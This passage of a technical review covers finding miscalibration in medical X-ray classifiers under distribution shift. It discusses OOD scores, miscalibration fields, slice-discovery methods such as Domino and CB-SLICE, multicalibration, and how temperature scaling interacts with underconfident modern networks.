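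$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau, \qquad H_1: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau,$$

where $M_{t_0}$ and $M_{t_1}$ are the performance before and after deployment.

The test for harm needs quite a few labelled examples from after deployment. Suppose accuracy was 0.81 on 1,000 labelled X-rays before release and is 0.75 on 1,000 new ones, and the hospital tolerates a loss of 0.02. The p-value is about 0.015, so the hospital can conclude that the loss exceeds its tolerance. With only 200 new labels and the same accuracy, the p-value is about 0.11, and the hospital can't draw that conclusion. The paper lists label scarcity among its open problems, along with how to find the patients who are most affected.

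The proposed workflow tests for harm only after a test for change has found something. This saves labels, but if the hospital checks only the images for change, a change in the reading rules will never trigger the test for harm. Labeling a small random sample of images, whether or not an alarm has sounded, would cover that case.

### Measuring the relation instead of assuming it

Defenders of OOD scores answer most of these objections by arguing that an indicator doesn't have to detect failures by itself if analysts use an audit sample to measure how it relates to the calibration gap.

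In the audit of 3,000 X-rays at a confidence of 0.80, the OOD score is a poor failure detector. Rejecting the unfamiliar third would catch only 47% of the errors, and 72% of the rejected predictions would be right. But the score still separates predictions with a gap of −0.08 from those with a gap of +0.08, which confidence can't do because it is the same for all of them. Conversely, if a model is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.60 and 95% of the time at 0.95, its confidence is a useful failure detector but there is no miscalibration to find.

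This answers Guérin and colleagues' objection. Correct predictions on unfamiliar X-rays and errors on familiar ones both count towards the measured accuracy of their cells, so the method doesn't assume that unfamiliar means wrong. It also answers the benchmark result, because the cells use the OOD score alongside confidence rather than in competition with it. Benign drift becomes a smaller problem too. If the labelled sample from a flagged week shows no meaningful gap, checking it has taken some of the radiologists' time but hasn't led anyone to distrust or retrain a sound model. The hospital can still use the test for harm if it replaces the loss of accuracy with the size of the calibration gap.

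The reply doesn't help when the features don't capture the shift. Suppose X-rays of the new lung disease come to make up a tenth of the familiar group, and the model wrongly answers "no finding" on all of them with a confidence of 0.80. Accuracy in the group falls from 0.88 to 0.79, and its gap goes from +0.08 to about −0.01. The group now looks almost perfectly calibrated, although the new X-rays have a gap of −0.80. New labels would show that something in the group had changed, but the OOD score wouldn't help identify which X-rays were responsible.

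It is unclear how much of the evidence on failure detection bears on calibration. Guérin and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues mostly measured errors or losses of accuracy. A loss of accuracy creates no calibration gap if confidence falls by the same amount, so a score that detects the loss hasn't necessarily found overconfidence. A score that misses errors may still identify a group where confidence is wrong. These results therefore don't show that OOD scores are useless for finding miscalibration, or that a better failure detector would find it.

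Finally, the reply relies on labels, which OOD scores and drift signals were supposed to make unnecessary. Once radiologists have labelled an audit sample, the analysts know which predictions were wrong. They could search those errors directly for groups where the model is overconfident, without deciding in advance to sort by unfamiliarity.

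## The case for finding miscalibrated regions from labelled errors

A model can be overconfident on X-rays that look ordinary. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers for collapsed lungs that rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often fail on patients without a drain, including untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Most chest X-rays show no drain, so an OOD score is unlikely to flag these patients, and analysts who check only unfamiliar X-rays would probably miss them.

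With labels, analysts can instead search for images on which the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, without assuming that those images are unfamiliar. Some may turn out to be, as they were in the matched comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Mapping the calibration gap

The most direct version of this idea comes from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model's answer for image $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The residual is $r_i = a_i - \hat p_i$, and its average over any group is the group's calibration gap. The miscalibration field gives the expected residual at each point of the input space:

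$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,a - \hat p \mid x\,].$$

A single residual says little about the field. At a confidence of 0.80, a right answer has a residual of +0.20 and a wrong one −0.80, whether or not the model is well calibrated. The method therefore averages the residuals of nearby labelled images, giving closer ones more weight:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i(x)\, r_i}{\sum_i K_i(x)}, \qquad K_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

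The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a labelled image's weight falls with distance. An image at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02.

The difficult choice is $\phi$, the representation in which the method measures distance. If it places overconfident and underconfident images side by side, their residuals cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to produce a $\phi$ that avoids this, by maximizing the average squared estimate:

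$$J(\phi) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \hat\delta(x_i)^2.$$

In the hospital group's audit, for example, half of the 1,000 unfamiliar X-rays came from the portable scanner and had a gap of −0.18, while the other half had a gap of +0.02. If $\phi$ mixes the two halves, every estimate is about −0.08 and $J$ is 0.0064. If $\phi$ separates them, $J$ rises to 0.0164, the average of 0.0324 and 0.0004, so training favours separating them.

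Unfortunately, training would favour something worse even more. A representation that puts every X-ray far from all the others makes each estimate equal to that X-ray's own residual. With 72% right answers, $J$ would then be $0.72 \times 0.04 + 0.28 \times 0.64$, about 0.21, and the map would contain nothing but noise. To prevent this, the loss includes a penalty on isolated points. The total weight around image $i$, its neighbourhood mass, is $m_i = \sum_j K_j(x_i)$, and the loss is

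$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -J(\phi) + \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl[\max(0,\; m_{\min} - m_i)\bigr]^2.$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set $m_{\min}$ to 20, so an image receives no penalty once the weights around it add up to 20. They choose the $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ that give the lowest Brier score when the estimated field is added to the confidences of separate validation data. They prove that for a fixed $\phi$, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant divided by the neighbourhood mass. The proof doesn't cover a $\phi$ learned from the residuals, and they leave open when the learned representation recovers the true pattern.

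One test used 10,000 synthetic points in two dimensions, with a known pattern of miscalibration. The points formed three clusters, and the model was overconfident in one, well calibrated in another and underconfident in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled. The kernel method used only the points, their confidences and the outcomes, and its estimates on held-out points correlated at 0.95 with the true pattern. In a harder test, the pattern alternated in waves between over- and underconfidence. When the waves were short, an ordinary network trained to predict the residuals directly had correlations near zero, while the kernel method still recovered most of the pattern.

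That is an easier setting than an X-ray archive, because the training split had 8,000 labelled points in two dimensions, while the hospital group has 3,000 labelled X-rays, each with perhaps a thousand features.

### Evidence from language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's real data come from language models, not image classifiers. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions, making 48 pairs, and compared the calibration error in the worst region found with the calibration error over the whole test set. In 18 pairs, the region's error was at least 0.06 higher. The worst regions in those pairs held 41% of the test examples on average, so they were not small groups of unusual inputs.

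The sign of the field has its usual meaning on three of the four collections. On the fourth, HH-RLHF, a model judges which of two responses people prefer, and its "confidence" is the probability of the first response, even when the model favours the second. If that probability is 0.10 and the true frequency is 0.20, the field is positive even though the model is overconfident in its own answer.

Two of the checks are also relevant to image models. In the first, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replaced the learned representation with the language model's own features. The resulting maps showed mostly broad overconfidence, with little variation between inputs. They contained a region worse than the overall average in 58% of pairs, compared with 80% for the learned representation. Inputs that are close together in a model's features can therefore have errors in opposite directions, which a plain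 average over neighbours hides. If the same is true for images, distance in the classifier's features, which several OOD scores are based on, may be a poor way to map miscalibration.

In the second check, they shuffled the training and validation labels, which removes any real pattern, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each of six pairs. For one small model on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the standard deviation of the map was 0.151 with shuffled labels and 0.170 with the real ones, so an analyst could hardly have told the two maps apart by looking at them. On held-out labels, however, the worst region's excess error was 0.025 after shuffling and 0.124 with the real labels. A striking map is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration until the gap is confirmed on labels that weren't used to draw it.

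The regions can also be hard to describe. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, each region mixed several school subjects. A hospital could still use such a region to correct a model's confidence scores, but couldn't use it to tell radiologists which patients to watch.

### Grouping errors so that people can name them

Slice discovery aims to find groups of inputs, called slices, that share an attribute a person can describe and on which the model does badly. Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, does this for images in three steps.

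It begins by computing features with a separate network, such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and a matching phrase similar feature vectors. Then it clusters the labelled images with a model that accounts for errors as well as appearance. Each group $j$ has a share $\pi_j$, a bell-shaped cloud of features, and its own frequencies of true and predicted classes. For image $i$ with features $z_i$, true class $y_i$ and predicted class $\hat y_i$, the clustering maximizes the sum over images of

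$$\log \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; P_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, P_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A very large $\gamma$ would group the X-rays by their combination of true and predicted class, whatever they looked like. With a $\gamma$ in between, the method can form a group of similar-looking X-rays that are mostly diseased but that the classifier mostly labels "no finding".

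To name a group, Domino averages the group's feature vectors and subtracts the average for its most common class, which removes what the group shares with other "diseased" X-rays. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose feature vector best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked an attribute that usually accompanied the class, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices. On photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

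In tests of trained classifiers on photographs, the share of top-ranked images that belonged to the true slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher with features from separate networks than with the classifier's own. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own features again did worst for rare slices and slices with wrong labels. They were competitive where the classifier relied on a correlated attribute, such as a chest drain, presumably because its features then encode that attribute. Even with labels, a search still has blind spots, because it can't separate images that its features don't distinguish.

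Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, changed the search itself. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours and looks for a set of images with both high loss and many links inside the set. With a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for including image $i$, a loss $l_i$, and $q_{ij} = 1$ if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$, it maximizes

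$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij}$$

subject to a limit on the total size. The table gives the percentage of the ten top-ranked images that belonged to the true slice, on a public benchmark built by Eyuboglu and colleagues. Spotlight and PlaneSpot are two other slice discovery methods.

| Method | Correlated attribute (%) | Rare subgroup (%) | Wrong labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
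| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

So even the best of the four filled much of its top ten with images from outside the slice it was supposed to find.

### When people read the groups

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusion from a page of images, which a benchmark with known slices doesn't show. The study used 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, described where the model seemed to fail. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or a random draw of the model's errors. The team then collected images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those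 images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

By this standard, 73% of descriptions were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. In just 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, all three students who saw the group described it in the same way.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct (60%) than Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions overall (61%). Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods look for errors, so they can return the few failures from a group that the model usually handles well. For example, twenty misread X-rays might all show a pacemaker even if the classifier is right on nearly every other patient with a pacemaker. The hospital therefore has to measure the gap on all X-rays with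 pacemakers, including those that the search left out.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to get better names by taking them from the attributes the model uses to classify images. Their method requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts describable attributes, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those attributes alone. CB-SLICE finds the attributes that would most change the model's answer if altered, clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those attributes, and names each cluster after the attributes that most determine which images belong to it.

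One test used pictures of land birds and water birds, usually shown against matching backgrounds. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so a watery background alone did not explain why it mistook others for water birds. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so this mistake, combined with a lake in the background, accounted for the wrong answers. On the same concept models, 78% to 83% of CB-SLICE's top-ranked images belonged to the true slice, compared with 62% to 72% of Domino's.

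The drawback is that someone has to annotate the attributes, including the one that causes the failure. The explanation applies to the concept model, so a hospital that uses an ordinary classifier would have to build a concept model on top of it or train a separate one, whose errors may differ.

### High error is not a calibration gap

None of these slice discovery methods looks for miscalibration as such. These invented groups of X-rays show how far the two goals can differ:

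| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Error rate | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred | 0.60 | 0.60 | 40% | 0 |
| Portable scanner | 0.80 | 0.62 | 38% | −0.18 |
| Familiar, clear | 0.80 | 0.88 | 12% | +0.08 |
| Early disease | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | −0.08 |

A search for errors would rank the blurred X-rays first, even though the model's confidence on them exactly matches its accuracy. The early-disease group would come last. A radiologist who sees 99% confidence there expects one error per hundred cases, but the model makes nine. The search would also rarely find underconfident groups, because they tend to have few errors.

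Clustering only the misclassified images, as CB-SLICE does, widens the difference. Accuracy in such a cluster is always zero, so the cluster's own gap is minus its mean confidence. The analysts would have to find every audited X-ray that fits the cluster's name and calculate the gap over all of them.

MCSD could be adapted to find miscalibrated regions with a simple change to its objective. Yu and colleagues use the loss $l_i$, which can be high for a merely uncertain prediction as well as for a confident error. Replacing it with $-r_i$ would direct the search towards coherent groups where the model is overconfident, and replacing it with $r_i$ would direct it towards underconfident ones. Benchmark results for finding errors don't show how well the modified search would work, because residuals are noisy and a gap of −0.08 is much harder to detect than an error rate of 40%.

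### Multicalibration and changes of mix

Suppose a search has produced a list of groups, whether from residuals, from error slices or from a doctor's suspicion. Multicalibration is a way to correct the model on all of them at once, even if they overlap. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, define it with a family $\mathcal{C}$ of weighting functions. Written with the residual $r = a - \hat p$, the condition is

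$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\,c(\hat p, x)\; r\,]\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If $c$ is 1 for some group and 0 elsewhere, the expectation equals the group's share of all images times its calibration gap. In the hospital audit, unfamiliar X-rays from the portable scanner were a sixth of the total and had a gap of −0.18. The expectation is therefore −0.03, and the model fails the condition with $\alpha = 0.01$. After correction, a group of that size could still have a gap of up to 0.06, and smaller groups could have larger ones.

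Deng and colleagues' algorithm repeats one step. It searches $\mathcal{C}$ for a function with $\mathbb{E}[c\,r] > \alpha$, adds a small multiple of that function to the confidences, keeps them between 0 and 1, and stops when no such function remains. ($\mathcal{C}$ also contains the negative of each function, so the step handles both signs.) If $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ is at most $B$ and the multiple is $\alpha/B$, the Brier score falls by at least

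$$2\,\frac{\alpha}{B}\,\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \frac{\alpha^2}{B^2}\,\mathbb{E}[c^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2}{B}$$

each time. The score starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so the loop ends after at most $B/\alpha^2$ corrections. The analysis assumes exact expectations, which a hospital has to estimate from labels. It also takes for granted that someone can find the offending function, which can be very expensive for a rich family.

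The link to drift comes from letting $c$ be a ratio of densities instead of a group. Let $p_S(x)$ be the density of images in the audit and $p_T(x)$ the density after the mix has changed. Under covariate shift, the relation of image to label stays the same. A fixed classifier then has the same chance of being right on a given image before and after, so $\delta(x)$ stays the same too. With $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the overall gap after the change is

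$$\mathbb{E}_T[r] = \int \delta(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx = \int \delta(x)\,w(x)\,p_S(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_S[\,w(x)\,r\,].$$

If $w$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, multicalibration on the audit data already guarantees that this is at most $\alpha$ in size. If $w$ isn't in the family but some $c$ in it comes close, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_T[r]\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}_S[c\,r]\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}_S[(w-c)\,r]\bigr| \le \alpha + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[(w-c)^2]},$$

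because a residual is never larger than 1 in size. Nobody needs to know in advance which shift will occur, only a family that covers it. According to Deng and colleagues, Kim and colleagues introduced this idea for estimating averages under the name universal adaptability. *HappyMap* extends it to prediction intervals, with an error bound of the same form.

The earlier change in hospital traffic fits this formula. When the shares of familiar, middle and unfamiliar X-rays went from equal thirds to 10%, 30% and 60%, the ratio $w$ was 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 in the three groups. With gaps of +0.08, 0 and −0.08, the weighted average is

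$$\tfrac13\,(0.3 \times 0.08 + 0.9 \times 0 - 1.8 \times 0.08) = -0.04,$$

the same figure as before. If the hospital first corrects the gap in each of the three groups to zero, the overall gap stays at zero for any new set of shares.

The guarantee fails if the ratio depends on something outside the family. For example, that correction doesn't separate the portable scanner from the rest of the unfamiliar X-rays. If the scanner's share of the unfamiliar group rises from 50% to 90%, the group's gap goes from 0 to −0.08. A family that includes the scanner would have covered this shift.

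The derivation also assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same, so it doesn't cover revised reading rules or a move to a clinic where disease is rarer. Every kind of image in the new mix must also have some chance of appearing in the audit. For an entirely new disease, $p_S(x)$ is zero and the ratio doesn't exist. Even when these assumptions hold, the result concerns one average, in which overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. To keep confidences right in each range, the family must contain each density ratio multiplied by an indicator for each confidence range, and checking all those combinations takes more labels.

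### What indicators add to a labelled search

A search that can use any feature of an image can find the patients without chest drains, but it needs many labels to distinguish a real region from one that appears by chance. The language-model collections had between 12,000 and 193,000 examples, mostly for training. With 3,000 labels, the hospital group would do better to start with a short list of candidate groups. OOD scores and drift signals can supply some of these, namely unfamiliar X-rays, X-rays from a flagged week, or unfamiliar X-rays from one scanner. The hospital group can then use half of the labels to search for other groups and keep the rest for measuring the gaps.

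Even then, only gaps that are large or affect many images will be clear. Suppose the second half of the audit contains 250 unfamiliar X-rays from the portable scanner. The standard error of their accuracy is about 0.03, so a gap of −0.18 is very unlikely to be noise. For a group of 50 X-rays, the standard error is nearly 0.07, and a gap of −0.08 could easily be noise. A high OOD score can be a reason to label more of the smaller group, but it can't show whether the gap is real.

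Indicators are also useful when a fifth hospital joins the group. The miscalibration field requires only an X-ray's features, so the software can estimate a gap there before a radiologist has labelled any images. But the formula returns a number even when every labelled X-ray is far away, and that number then depends on whichever one is closest. The neighbourhood mass reveals this problem because it is close to zero when no labelled X-ray is nearby. It works much like an OOD score, with the labelled audit sample as the reference set. X-rays with low mass are good candidates for the next labels because the audit contains little evidence about them, but low mass doesn't imply that the model is overconfident at the fifth hospital.

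High mass doesn't guarantee that the estimated calibration gap is right for the fifth hospital. If the features miss relevant differences, its X-rays can fall among well-labelled ones and be assigned a gap measured on different people. Only a random sample of labels from that hospital can reveal this error.

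## Does unfamiliarity predict the direction of the error?

Until radiologists have labelled a random sample at the fifth hospital, anyone who sees high OOD scores there has to guess whether the model is over- or underconfident. For years, the standard guess was overconfidence. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that large networks were overconfident on familiar images. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) then compared many ways of estimating uncertainty and found that calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training set. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarizes their result: corrections fitted after training are insufficient under shift, while ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, work better.

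Both studies tested networks that are now old, and several newer networks are underconfident on familiar images. A high OOD score may therefore not always mean overconfidence, so a hospital can't safely lower the confidence on unfamiliar X-rays without first measuring whether its network is overconfident on them.

### Recent networks that start underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established ImageNet classifiers with three recent ones. The established ones were ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), and Swin, a transformer that processes images at several scales. The recent ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. All three recent networks had trained on a much larger collection of images before ImageNet.

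On familiar photographs, the recent networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. The reliability diagrams show that the recent networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy.

The team then tested all six on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 kinds of corruption at five severities) and on two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

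| Test images | Older networks | Recent networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, increasing severity | ECE rises | ECE falls |
| ImageNet-V2 | ECE rises by 0.016 to 0.051 | ECE falls by 0.022 to 0.037 |
| ImageNet-A | ECE rises a lot | ECE changes little |

Accuracy fell in every case, including those where ECE also fell. According to the reliability diagrams, shift lowered accuracy more than confidence in all six networks. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The recent ones went from underconfident to roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident, except ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident even under severe shift.

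The ImageNet-A result is less informative than the others for ResNet-50, because the dataset's makers chose images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. A network that gets almost every image wrong is overconfident at almost any confidence level. Hekler and colleagues leave open what causes the difference between generations, and six networks are too few to explain it, since the recent ones differ from the older ones in architecture, training data and regularization at once.

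Hekler and colleagues found that architecture alone doesn't determine the direction of the error. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical collections: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated on all four. They tested shift only on the skin lesions, using 15 kinds of corruption, and ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The ConvNeXt design therefore became worse calibrated under shift on skin lesions, although it had become better calibrated under shift on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet behaviour comes from extensive pretraining on similar images, which a hospital usually can't provide for X-rays.

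### A starting gap and a slope

The old and new findings fit together if shift usually moves the calibration gap downwards, and the gap on familiar images decides whether it ends up positive or negative. The simplest way to write this is a straight line,

$$g(s) = a - b\,s,$$

where $s$ is the size of the shift, $a$ is the gap on familiar images, and $b$ is how fast the gap falls. The fall $b\,s$ equals the loss of accuracy minus the loss of confidence, so $b$ is zero for a model whose confidence falls exactly as much as its accuracy.

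Two invented X-ray classifiers have the same slope, $b = 0.10$. The older one starts overconfident, with $a = -0.03$, and the newer one starts underconfident, with $a = +0.08$. The last column shows either model after recalibration on familiar X-rays, which sets $a$ to zero.

| Shift $s$ | Older model | Newer model | Either one, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.03 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
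| 0.8 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 1.2 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

If all of a model's predictions err in the same direction, its ECE is the absolute value of the gap. In that case, the older model's ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.15, as in the studies from 2017 and 2019. The newer model's ECE falls from 0.08 to zero at $s = a/b$, then rises again beyond that point because the newer model is now overconfident too.

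We should expect a downward slope when the shift is severe. With $K$ classes, the confidence can't be lower than $1/K$. If the classes are equally common, accuracy also falls to about $1/K$ once the images are so degraded that the model is only guessing, so the gap can't be above zero. An underconfident model must therefore lose its positive gap by the time the images are that degraded.

This argument doesn't cover mild shifts, or unfamiliar images that are no harder to classify. Corruptions remove information, and benchmark makers often look for images that cause errors, so the published results come mostly from harder images. If the young lungs at the student clinic are easier to classify, accuracy may rise more than confidence, and the gap would go up.

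### Recalibration can remove a useful margin

The newer model's positive gap on familiar X-rays means it is underconfident there, so its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling on familiar X-rays corrects the underconfidence by raising all confidences, but this also removes the margin. At $s = 0.8$ in the table, the original model has a gap of zero, while the recalibrated model is overconfident, with a gap of −0.08.

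Recalibration makes an underconfident model worse when the new gap is larger in size than the old one:

$$b\,s > |a - b\,s| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{a}{2b}.$$

For the newer model this happens beyond $s = 0.4$, half the shift at which it would have become overconfident without recalibration. The harm grows until $s = a/b$ and then stays at $a$, which is 0.08 here. For a model that starts overconfident, recalibration lowers confidences and reduces the gap at every shift, by 0.03 in the example.

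Temperature scaling doesn't change every confidence by the same amount. With two classes, a temperature of 0.7 raises a confidence of 0.80 to 0.88 and a confidence of 0.70 to 0.77. The formula treats these changes as equal, which is close enough to predict the direction of the error.

Its predictions mostly match what Hekler and colleagues observed. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. It also lowered ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate, but raised it on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the three more flexible methods they tried also did harm at those severities. But temperature scaling helped ResNet-50 and the ViT on both sets of real photographs.

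Even after recalibration and under severe shift, the recent networks had lower ECE than the older ones, so none of this is a reason to return to an older network. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, although a user who expects images like those in ImageNet-A would have reason to omit the scaling.

A small study of chest X-rays shows that the same effect can be hard to see between two hospitals. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, 2026) trained two convolutional networks on CheXpert to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. The best temperatures on CheXpert were between 0.75 and 0.82, so both networks were underconfident there, though the team had only 202 images for fitting the temperatures. When the team applied these temperatures to MIMIC-CXR, ECE changed by at most 0.006 in either direction.

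Mean confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, but the rise would also have occurred at the original hospital, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The Brier score, which counts both kinds of answer, gives only weak evidence of harm. It got worse in three of the four cases, by no more than 0.005.

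### Satellite images under cloud

The starting gap matters less when the shift is very large. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features) on four collections of satellite and aerial images. Eight had been trained on such images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The team kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

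On clean images, average ECE was 0.034 for the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and 0.038 for those trained on photographs. With cloud at severity 3, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34, average ECE rose to about 0.35, and almost every model became overconfident. If almost all of that calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence was still nearly 0.70, so it fell by only about 0.15 while accuracy fell by 0.50. When accuracy falls so much more than confidence, a gap of a few hundredths between them on clean images makes little difference to whether a model ends up overconfident.

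The slopes differed a lot between encoders. At the same cloud severity, the average ECE was 0.40 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and 0.24 for those trained on photographs, and the first group was worse in all 15 combinations of damage and severity. The ranking of the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under this cloud, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

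Two encoders with nearly the same clean ECE show the separate roles of $a$ and $b$. The last three columns give the change in ECE from temperature scaling fitted on clean images.

| Encoder | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud 3 | Scaling, cloud 1 | Scaling, cloud 3 | Scaling, cloud 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | −0.011 | +0.069 | +0.083 |
| Prithvi | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.065 | −0.066 | −0.057 |

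The most likely explanation is that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images and Prithvi was overconfident. If so, the formula predicts a constant improvement of about 0.06 for Prithvi, close to the observed improvement. For Swin-Tiny, it predicts a benefit that turns into harm and levels off at about 0.06. The observed harm levelled off slightly higher.

The two encoders' starting gaps would account for only about 0.13 of the 0.50 difference between them at severity 3. The rest came from Prithvi's much steeper slope. An indicator that measured only the amount of cloud in an image would give both encoders the same score, although one is off by 0.09 and the other by 0.59.

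At severity 3, temperature scaling changed the average ECE of the 16 encoders trained on satellite and aerial images only from 0.400 to 0.403, but it made calibration worse for 10 of them and better for 6. A hospital could therefore see temperature scaling clearly improve or worsen its own model's calibration, even if a benchmark reports that the method has no effect under shift.

OOD scores that measure distance in a classifier's own feature space may change least in some of the models that become most overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues compared how the test images were arranged in feature space before and after damage. The arrangement changed less in the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, whose classifiers were also more overconfident. Across the 15 trained encoders, a smaller change went with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of damage type and severity. The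 median rank correlation was 0.39, but only 6 of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. These correlations don't establish a cause, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the lowest share of confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot.

Deferral, a common safeguard that passes the 10% least confident predictions to a person, also stopped working. It should raise accuracy on the remaining predictions, but as cloud and noise increased, the gain shrank towards zero and became slightly negative for a few encoders, because wrong answers were no longer less confident than right ones. This failure is separate from a negative calibration gap, since lowering all confidences equally wouldn't change which predictions get deferred.

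These results come from simulated damage and fixed encoders, and much of the damage was extreme. At the highest severity of cloud, average accuracy was 0.15. The results are good evidence that slopes vary between models, but the sizes of the slopes won't apply to milder changes, such as a hospital buying a scanner that produces slightly grainier images.

### Creating a margin on purpose

If starting out underconfident helps a model under shift, developers could make it underconfident deliberately. Several of the methods that did best in Roschewitz and colleagues' study of 420 trained models seem to do this. The study's eight tasks involved real changes, such as new mammography scanners, differently stained tissue slides, and a move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR.

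The most effective correction for a single network was to show the calibration method some irrelevant pictures. For temperature scaling, the procedure is:

1. Collect photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as there are calibration images.
2. Give each one an equal probability for every class as its label, so 0.5 and 0.5 for "diseased" and "no finding".
3. Fit one temperature on the calibration images and the textures together.

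Texture photographs raise the temperature unless the network's confidence on them is already low, and the higher temperature also lowers confidence on ordinary X-rays. Methods exposed to these textures had the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even where the textures looked nothing like the images. On several tasks, though, their calibration was clearly worse on familiar images, which is what a positive $a$ would produce.

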